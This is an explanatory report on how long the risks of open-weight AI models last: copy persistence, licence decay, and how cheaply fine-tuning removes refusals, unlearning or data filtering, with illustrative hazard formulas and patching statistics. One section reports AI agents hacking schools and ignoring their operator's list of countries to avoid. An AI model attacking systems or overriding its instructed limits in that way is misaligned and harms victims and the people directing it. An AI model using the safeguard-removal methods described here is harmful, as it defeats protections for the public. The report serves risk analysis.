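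A popular model can quickly reach many computers. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models, lists 410,100 downloads of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 within a month of its release on 4 September 2026. The number of people who hold the model could be lower, because one user may download the same files many times, or higher, because one copy may serve a whole company.

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a developer who finds a flaw can only publish a corrected version and ask them to switch. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt an update. Tse and colleagues add that these developers cannot detect patterns of abuse, so they may not know that a correction is urgent.

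Anyone with a copy of the weights can upload them again, under the same name or a different one. The developer can ask the new host to take them down, but this works only if the developer finds the copy, the host cooperates and the licence forbids sharing. Licences often allow sharing. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news item on Hugging Face's figures, reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters (individual weights) carry fairly permissive licences, which normally let people pass on the files as well as adapt them.

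Many of the versions in circulation are compressed, with each weight stored less precisely. Storing 70 billion weights at four bits each instead of 16 reduces their size from 140 gigabytes to 35. The compressed model usually loses some accuracy but runs on smaller machines. It is a different file, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss it. Developers can try to recognise such versions by building an identifying pattern into the weights or by inferring which model a suspect version came from. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort, but that the methods make anonymous misuse harder.

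People make derivatives of a published model by fine-tuning it or by merging its weights with those of other models. According to 钛媒体, people had made more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, by August 2026. All of these would remain if Alibaba deleted its original files.

A capability can persist even if someone deletes every copy of the weights, including modified copies. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. The new model can acquire much of the old one's ability without containing any of its weights.

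### What taking down the original achieves

In 2023 Meta lost control of a model it had not published. On 24 February it offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence. According to CyberScoop, Meta said it would approve applicants case by case. A week later somebody posted a link to the entire package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there was no central server that Meta could ask to have shut down.

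Users soon put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face as well, and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. These requests could remove the easiest copies to find, but not those on private disks. People who had used the torrent had never applied to Meta or agreed to its terms.

Bengio and colleagues consider the removal of a well-known page a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not look further when a link is dead. Motivated people can still find a copy elsewhere or get one from somebody who saved it. Like a cordon around contaminated ground, a takedown keeps most people away without removing the hazard.

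### The chance that no copy survives

Suppose that 10,000 people each hold a copy of a model and are asked to delete it. Nobody can enforce the request, so it would be remarkable if each person independently complied with a probability of 0.99. Even then, about 100 copies would remain on average. The chance that no copies remain is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44.

In general, if n people hold a model and each deletes it with probability d, the expected number of remaining copies is n × (1 − d) and the chance that none remains is dⁿ. The result depends heavily on how many people had the model to begin with:

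| Holders | Chance that each deletes | Expected copies left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 100 | 2 in 10^44 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | 37% |

Published weights are hard to lose mainly because many people download copies. A model that only 20 people downloaded may well disappear when its page does.

In practice, holders don't act independently. A court order or a decision by a large cloud company could remove many copies at once, so the chance of losing every copy is higher than these figures. But holders also differ in how much they want the model, and those who intend to misuse it are presumably the least likely to delete it when asked. If even one of the 10,000 holders is certain to keep a copy, the chance that every copy disappears is zero.

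The surviving copies of a model also matter more than the last traces of a chemical. In the simple half-life model, a deposit loses 99 per cent of its mass in just under seven half-lives, and the remaining one per cent keeps shrinking because no new agent forms in the field. When 9,900 of 10,000 copies of a model are gone, the other 100 work exactly as before, and their owners can replace the missing ones. If each copy were copied once a day, 100 copies would become more than 10,000 within a week, and a single copy would pass 10,000 within two weeks. In practice, one upload is enough to replace them, since thousands of people can download from the same page.

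Removing 99 per cent of a chemical agent from a road may make the road safe to drive on, but removing the same share of a model's copies makes the model harder to find, and the work may have to start again after the next upload.

### Licence terms fade while the weights remain

A developer who cannot recall a model can still try to limit its use through a licence that forbids, for example, surveillance or writing malware. But the licence is text that accompanies the files. Someone who fine-tunes the model gets its abilities automatically, while the terms appear on the new version's page only if that person restates them.

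*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) traces how public models on Hugging Face derive from one another. It uses the records of 2,142,823 model repositories, collected in October 2025, and identifies 1,033,781 links between a model and another derived from it. The study found 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, along with 133,812 descendants up to ten generations away. A program searched the licence texts for restrictions. On a sample of 200 licences that a person and a language model had also classified, it was right 95 per cent of the time.

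The proportion of descendants that still showed a restriction fell with a half-life of 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59 per cent of direct derivatives show one, as do 35 per cent of the second generation, 12 per cent of the fourth and between 2 and 3 per cent of the seventh. The curve fits the data closely and has the same form as the decay of a chemical deposit. But it describes the loss of the developer's conditions, and it is measured in generations of modification rather than hours, so a model that nobody modifies keeps its licence page indefinitely.

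Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from public records which terms apply to a model. An outsider could do so for only 38 per cent of direct derivatives (the first generation). The share rose above half at times between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26 per cent in the sixth and 9 per cent in the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because it is the first in which the share is no more than a fifth. The horizon depends on that threshold, and at 40 per cent it would be the first generation.

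Merging makes the loss of licence restrictions slightly worse. When the parents of a merged model had conflicting licences, 6.6 per cent of the merged models carried a permissive one, compared with 4.5 per cent when all the parents whose licences the researchers could assess were restrictive. Differences in the models' ages may account for part of the gap.

Openness alone does not explain the loss. For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied the Python Package Index, a public collection of software in which each package has a machine-readable list of the others it depends on. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for the strictest, and followed the packages that depend on those with the strictest licences. The average score fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The two measures differ, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. The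 comparison suggests that terms last longer when a record of origin stays attached to the product. Hugging Face could require such records, but in the researchers' simulations, a rule that derivatives inherit their parents' terms had almost no effect when the platform enforced it in half the cases. Many model families also have no stated terms to inherit.

The study covers one platform at one time, and a restriction that has vanished from a web page may still be legally binding. But its disappearance removes the evidence somebody would need to notice a breach and prove it. This matters most for companies that want to obey the rules and for investigators tracing a model's origin, and less for a person planning a cyberattack, who would probably ignore the licence anyway.

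Models become even harder to trace when developers build them into applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 2,104 cases in which an application used a model that came with a complete licence text and copyright notice. The application kept the notice in only 121 of those cases, or 5.75 per cent.

### Removing a model from products

Missing records are a problem even for a company that wants to remove a model. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees warned about American businesses' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They said that if the models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

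The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the report jointly with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In their foreword, the chairmen base those figures on earlier technology. Congress funded a 5-billion-dollar programme to replace network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, years after a House committee had warned against the equipment. The chairmen see the same pattern emerging in AI. They argue that derivatives are far harder to trace than equipment, since people can rename a model and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also argue that replacing the derivatives "can take months of work".

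Estimates of months for each replacement and years for a whole economy can both be right, because many firms would first have to find out which models they are running. They may find many Chinese models, which account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, although downloads are an imperfect measure of use. The estimate of years is a forecast by analogy, and it comes from politicians who want the United States to build competing open-weight models and so have a reason to stress the harm of waiting.

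Replacing a model in this way ends a company's dependence on it but does not reduce what others can do with the weights. A country could remove a model from all of its businesses and still have to defend itself against attackers who use it.

### What can make a copy useless

Weights can harm people only if somebody can run them, and the largest models need expensive hardware. In most months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open-weight model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, according to 钛媒体. Even at four bits per weight, a model with 2.78 trillion parameters takes up about 1.4 terabytes and would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store its weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the most capable open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the computers and skills to run and fine-tune them.

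Model weights can be stored on an ordinary hard disk. Somebody who can't afford the chips to run them can keep the file until chips get cheaper, or rent time on somebody else's. Chips, unlike weights, are physical goods that a factory has to make one by one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against relying on restricted access to models, therefore likens weights to encryption software and contrasts them with centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It recommends directing controls at hardware, which authorities can physically check. Such controls could limit how many people can use a large model at once, but they wouldn't reduce the number of stored copies.

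Stored weights can become unusable over time. When a disk fails, any file on it without a backup is lost. Programmers also drop support for older models and formats as they update the software that runs them, so after ten years an intact file may not open in any current program.

Disk failure and software obsolescence are the closest equivalents to weathering for a published model, but a holder can usually prevent or reverse them. Copying the file to a new disk every few years guards against disk failure. Keeping the old software with the weights, or converting them to a newer format, keeps them usable. A model could become unusable within a decade if everyone forgets it, but it will last as long as a few people look after it.

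## What later training does to safeguards and capabilities

Stored weights don't change on their own, but further training can remove a safeguard, weaken a capability, or restore a capability that the developer removed before release. Safeguards, capabilities, and the removal of capabilities each last for different lengths of time. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard may be able to do so in an afternoon, while the capability it restricted remains for as long as the file exists.

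A released model's weights don't change with time alone, so researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how much further training it takes to undo it. They count that training in steps (one step is one round of adjustments to the weights), tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads during training) or dollars of computing time.

How soon somebody does that work depends on how many people are able and willing to do it. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with many users, who only need to download it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people could remove a safeguard, and that each has a 1 per cent chance in any month of doing so and publishing the result. The chance that nobody does so in the first month is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If a stronger safeguard leaves only ten people able to remove it, that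 chance rises to 90 per cent, and the average wait is just over ten months. Making a safeguard harder to remove therefore delays its removal only if the added difficulty excludes most of the people who would try.

### Why refusals come off easily

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers usually add refusals afterwards, in a much shorter stage called post-training, which leaves that knowledge intact. In 2023 Jain and colleagues described the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that the model still has and that a little more fine-tuning can revive.

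Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical notes may accidentally end up with one that refuses less than the original. Other people remove safeguards deliberately. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of published text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

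Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025, it tested what the larger model could do without its refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained that model further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its ability on general tests such as a set of difficult science questions.

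A model's refusals can hide what it is able to do. On a test that asks for written answers about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused. After retraining, it scored above the human experts' baseline of roughly 20 per cent. Some of that gain was new ability, since the team had also trained the model on biology and on searching the web, but some came from ability the released model already had.

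In cybersecurity the same effort achieved little. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training it on 264 practice challenges raised its score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error. Without hints, it completed nothing on simulated computer networks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. Fine-tuning could not easily add skills that the model had not learned in its extensive earlier training.

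The retrained model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on nearly all of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss was also below "High", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

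OpenAI was judging its own release, and the team acknowledged that larger training sets or better tools might have drawn more capability from the model. But it did not give rival open-weight models comparable training, so the study probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. The study was still far more informative than counting refusals. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines' work on Inkling is another example of such testing.

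### Forgetting happens in one copy

Fine-tuning can also damage a capability. Training a model to improve at one subject may overwrite what it had learned about another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A hospital could, in principle, train a model so heavily on medical notes that it became worse at writing code, including malicious code.

Only the hospital's copy would change, and the hospital could go back to the original file. The same applies when a developer trains a dangerous capability out of its own copy of a model after release.

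Removing a safeguard through later training seems to do little damage to the rest of the model, which limits how much forgetting protects people. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured this damage in models that learn patterns in proteins much as chatbots learn patterns in text. They left viral proteins out of the original training, then trained the models on them. In a model with 650 million parameters, this closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats (the standard unit) in prediction error on viral proteins. The error on other proteins grew by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, less than a tenth of the improvement.

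### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, so researchers have tried to remove it from finished models through further training, called unlearning. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on an unwanted subject in a random direction while keeping it steady on other subjects. Another, circuit breaking, diverts the processing of harmful material so that the model can no longer use it. Researchers test how long the effects last by fine-tuning the treated model and measuring how soon its scores on the unwanted subject recover.

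Capabilities that safeguards suppress recover quickly under later training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking soon failed even when they fine-tuned the model on general text not chosen for its biology. A model can hardly relearn specialised biology from such text, so the knowledge had probably remained in the weights.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates fine-tuning by an attacker and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack is less effective. Tamirisa and colleagues published a prominent version in 2024. Qi and colleagues tested it later that year and found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and less capable on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their own comparison, partly for those reasons and partly because it was resource-intensive and hard to run reliably.

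According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of a defence against later training often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. An attacker can vary the data, the length of training and much else, so a defence prepared for one narrow class of attack may fail against another, even if its inventors were careful.

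### Deep Ignorance

Filtering happens earlier, by removing material from the data before training. An attacker then has to teach the model something new, which should take longer than uncovering something it has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had tried to remove dual-use biology, meaning research that could help both medicine and weapons.

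A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. The stricter filter discarded every document with two or more of these terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. The milder filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed suspect documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

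To measure what the filtered models didn't know, the team used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

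O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on general text, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge. An attack that interferes with a model's internal activity without retraining it raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the harder one, so the team suspects that it made the models better at guessing.

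The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when each question came with the relevant abstract.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, so it is a reasonable defence to add to filtering. But no model in the study, including those with both defences, withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

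How much this failure matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that if dangerous information is easy to find, a model adds little because a person can look it up without one. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. If the same holds for models, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would be a worse research assistant in it, even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

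Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other teams filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic output than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge without any specific knowledge. They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, but this brought no convincing improvement.

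The models in this study were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and had no training as chatbots, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from doing laboratory work. Under the same attacks, filtering lasted much longer than the post-training alternatives, but the study does not establish that the protection lasts long enough to stop a determined person.

### The price of putting knowledge back

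O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 10,000 steps is not very much, because somebody equipped to run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs roughly 50 dollars. They assume that the 17 hours on two chips reported in *Deep Ignorance* covered all four of its fine-tuning runs. If each run took that long, the price would be about 170 dollars, which would deter few additional people.

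The data may be a bigger obstacle than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection of documents that, with its accompanying tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000. Somebody assembling truly dangerous material would also need the expertise to recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues, who favour filtering, concede that nobody yet understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to the results of training on it.

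For some models, the data filtered out of training is already available in research databases. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering worked better as the models grew. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. The effect was uneven, with a single family of viruses accounting for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in basic prediction.

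Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the performance. The largest model was the most expensive to fine-tune, at between 47 and 79 dollars. This is a serious result for biology, where developers have preferred filtering as the safeguard for published models. The filter became more effective as model size increased but remained cheap to undo, so its effectiveness does not show how hard it is to reverse.

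Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the absence last longer by combining filtering with a kind of unlearning during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered medical documents out of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Then they counted how many tokens of medical text would bring each model level with an unfiltered one:

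| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression tripled the training needed in the smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in the largest. RMU, applied after pretraining, increased it by less than half at every size. The models lost little general ability, although they became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

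In both studies, restoring the knowledge took a tiny fraction of the training used to build the model. The largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and the 2.09 million tokens used to restore its knowledge were roughly a ten-thousandth of that. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* were about one part in 1,800 of the original training. The two studies define recovery differently, so their figures can't be compared directly.

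The studies disagree about whether filtering alone becomes more durable in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for filtering alone fall slightly with size, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more training to recover. The effect of model size may differ between proteins and text. The trend matters a great deal because the leading open-weight models have hundreds of times as many parameters as any model in these experiments, but it is too uncertain to extrapolate.

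### Partial filtering in released models

Developers of leading models have filtered less thoroughly than the researchers did. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two performed about equally well in biology, so the halving had no substantial effect. A model trained on half of a large collection may still learn most of the facts in it. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works depends heavily on how developers do it, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to compare their methods.

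The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, released it as open weights in November, and published unusually specific figures for it. According to its Kimi website, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, writes that the model's hacking ability rose as this training continued. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

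Moonshot then compared versions of the model on an in-house test that uses real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version had three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the released model on 81 per cent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3 and 85.7 per cent for V4.1-Flash, a competing open-weight model from DeepSeek.

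The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Even so, its hacking score was almost 48 points higher than its predecessor's, which is five sixths of the 57 points it would have gained without the removals.

Two things probably limited the effect. First, hacking draws on the same ordinary programming skills that Moonshot wanted to keep, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive security as an unsolved problem for filtering. Second, the removals Moonshot described affected later stages of training, after Kimi K3 had learned from its pretraining text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start of pretraining.

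These scores describe the model as released and don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, though an attacker may not bother to fine-tune a model that already succeeds four times in five. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found the released model highly capable. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic released in June 2026 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

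Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, which is narrower than making the model harmless. It says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A cut of 9.5 points may be enough for that, but organisations defending against the model still face far greater hacking ability than Kimi K3 had.

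## How the danger changes while the model stays the same

Somebody who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro today and never retrains it will have the same model in 2030. By then, more people may be able to afford the hardware to run it, programmers may have built better tools around it, and software companies may have fixed many of the flaws it can exploit now. These changes could make the model much more or much less dangerous.

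A simple formula combines these influences:

H(t) = A(t) × C(t) × V(t)

At time t after release, A(t) is the number of actors able to use the weights, C(t) is how much harmful capability they can get from the weights, and V(t) is the share of targets still undefended. If each factor is scaled to equal 1 on release day, H(t) is the hazard as a multiple of its release-day level. The formula is an illustration, not an established model of AI risk.

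In the half-life formula for a chemical deposit, the hazard can only fall. For a released model, A and C tend to rise while V tends to fall, so the hazard can rise or fall. It ends only if one of the factors reaches zero. A and C are unlikely to reach zero for a widely copied model, so V is the factor that other people can do most to reduce.

### An invented case

Suppose that C stays at 1 and that A doubles every year as hardware gets cheaper. Suppose also that

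V(t) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/2)^(t/6)

with t in months. A tenth of all targets never get any protection, and defenders protect half of the other remaining targets every six months.

| Months after release | A | V | H | H if V never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 4 |
| 36 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 8 |
| 48 | 16 | 0.10 | 1.66 | 16 |

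The hazard reaches its lowest point, 0.6, after about 19 months and returns to its release-day level after about 38. After that, its growth approaches a doubling every year, because defenders have almost nothing left to gain. Someone who measured the hazard after one year and again after two would find it well below the starting level both times, and might conclude that it was fading like a chemical deposit.

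The tenth of targets that stay unprotected causes the later rise. Without it, the hazard would halve every year and fall to a sixteenth of its original level after four years. If 5 per cent of targets stayed unprotected instead of 10, the hazard would take about 51 months to return to its starting level.

The formula leaves out some important factors. Attackers can search the internet for unprotected systems, so the last unprotected tenth may attract most of the attacks. But twice as many attackers may not do twice as much harm, since the second gang to break into a company may find little left to steal. The number of attackers also can't double forever, because only so many people want to cause this kind of harm.

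### Who can use a model, and how well

Cheaper chips raise A most for the largest models, which few people can run today, and make little difference for small ones. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) noted that many prominent image generators could already run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

Counting people can also miss how much one person can do. On 31 August 2026, a single operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) recounts the findings of GreyNoise, a security company that investigated the campaign. The agents wrote attacks for two flaws that had become public four days earlier, and broke into the first victim's system in under four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted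 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but they ignored the list.

The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. In a case like this, the number of people who hold the weights matters less than the number of agents each can afford to run. Falling computing prices could therefore increase the harm even without any new attackers.

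C rises when people find better ways to use the same model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers released about 1,000 worked examples that can teach an existing model to reason at length before it answers, which helps with difficult problems. Anyone who had kept Meta's weights could then cheaply try to add this skill.

Better tools and preparation can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, against the Firefox browser. The project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. Once the setup was ready, each successful attack took about $1,000 of computing. An attacker who obtained a finished setup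 could skip most of the expensive preparation.

Such gains are not guaranteed. Epoch AI spent about as much attacking Google's Chrome browser and never succeeded, although Ament and colleagues caution that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Retraining gpt-oss for hacking had also achieved little. A developer who wants a safety margin for later improvements therefore has to guess how large they will be, and their size may differ from one skill to the next.

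### Patching

For attacks on software, V depends mainly on how quickly organisations install patches. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. For Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR), the security company Qualys analysed more than a billion records of how organisations dealt with these flaws. In 2025, 35 per cent of cases were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent the year before, and about 9 per cent stayed unfixed far longer (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

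If the other cases closed at a steady rate, half of those remaining would close about every two weeks. In the invented example this takes six months, but the share that stays unprotected is almost the same in both.

These figures describe one known flaw at a time, but the total number of cases is also growing, from 68.7 million in Qualys's 2022 data to 527.3 million in 2025. Organisations closed more cases in 2025 than in any earlier year, yet the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million in 2022 to 184 million in 2025. According to CyberScoop, the organisations in Verizon's report fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38 per cent, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

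Qualys sells products that automate this work, so it has a reason to argue that patching by hand has reached its limit. Verizon's figures aren't an independent check, because Qualys contributed to them. All this data also predates the strongest models of 2026. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that V falls quickly across all software just because organisations deal with most individual flaws within a month.

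Some protection comes too late however fast organisations work. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 29 per cent of the flaws in CISA's 2025 data before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, even the best-resourced organisations can patch only 30 to 40 per cent of critical flaws in the first week, according to *Verizon DBIR* (Culafi, 2026). The attack on the print-management program began four days after the flaws became public.

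### When a fix helps attackers

A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new and work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take a lot of time and skill. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that the time has fallen from "months to mere hours" as attackers adopt AI. Google has found an AI tool designed to turn patches into attacks, according to *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026).

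Epoch AI's Firefox experiment used the days between when Mozilla publishes a fix and when it reaches users' computers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read a fix before the update goes out. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to attack all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. It had up to 48 hours for each and needed only 12 in its fastest attempt. The resulting web page could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the visitor opened the page.

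To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unreported flaw in addition to the published fix. Epoch AI told Mozilla about the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the version of 27 October. The experiment therefore made later attacks of the same kind harder. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Even a hint about a flaw can be enough for AI agents to find it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public patch was available. Open-source projects often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, which becomes riskier if a rumour is all an attacker needs. In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a language behind most websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang write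 that attack attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix.

In the formula, a published fix lowers V as people install it, but it can raise C immediately. So someone who never updates may be in more danger after the fix than before.

Defenders can use AI in the same way. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a run that confirmed and generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The run cost $1.2 million in computing, or about $1,270 per flaw. That is close to what Epoch AI paid for each attack on Firefox, although the tasks are too different to compare directly. A patch protects nobody until the programmers who maintain Linux accept it and users install it, so making patches cheaper to generate moves the delay to those steps.

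Organisations also can't simply install every patch at once. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) noted that the race to patch flaws found by AI can itself cause glitches. The article followed a week of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere, though the US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them. Testing each patch before installing it leaves a hospital exposed for longer, but skipping the tests may shut down its own systems.

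### How much the early months show

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in autumn 2026 that fears about them had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month with little evidence that much had changed. He thought that even a leak of the weights of Claude Mythos, the closed Anthropic model that had caused alarm in April, would have led to more attacks but no catastrophe.

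*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits the argument a few weeks later, after a wave of critical flaws that some called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by it but admits to being "nervous about it". He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only if victims visit the attacker's page. He also reads the reported strain on security teams as a sign that defences are working.

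Lambert was right to treat the first month as evidence, since a model that gave every criminal immediate access to every computer would have had visible effects. But a quiet first month is weak evidence about the second or third year. Attackers need time to learn what a model can do, build tools and find cheaper hardware, and investigators may discover a break-in months after it happened. In the invented case above, the hazard stays below its release-day level for more than three years, then rises above it.

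### EternalBlue

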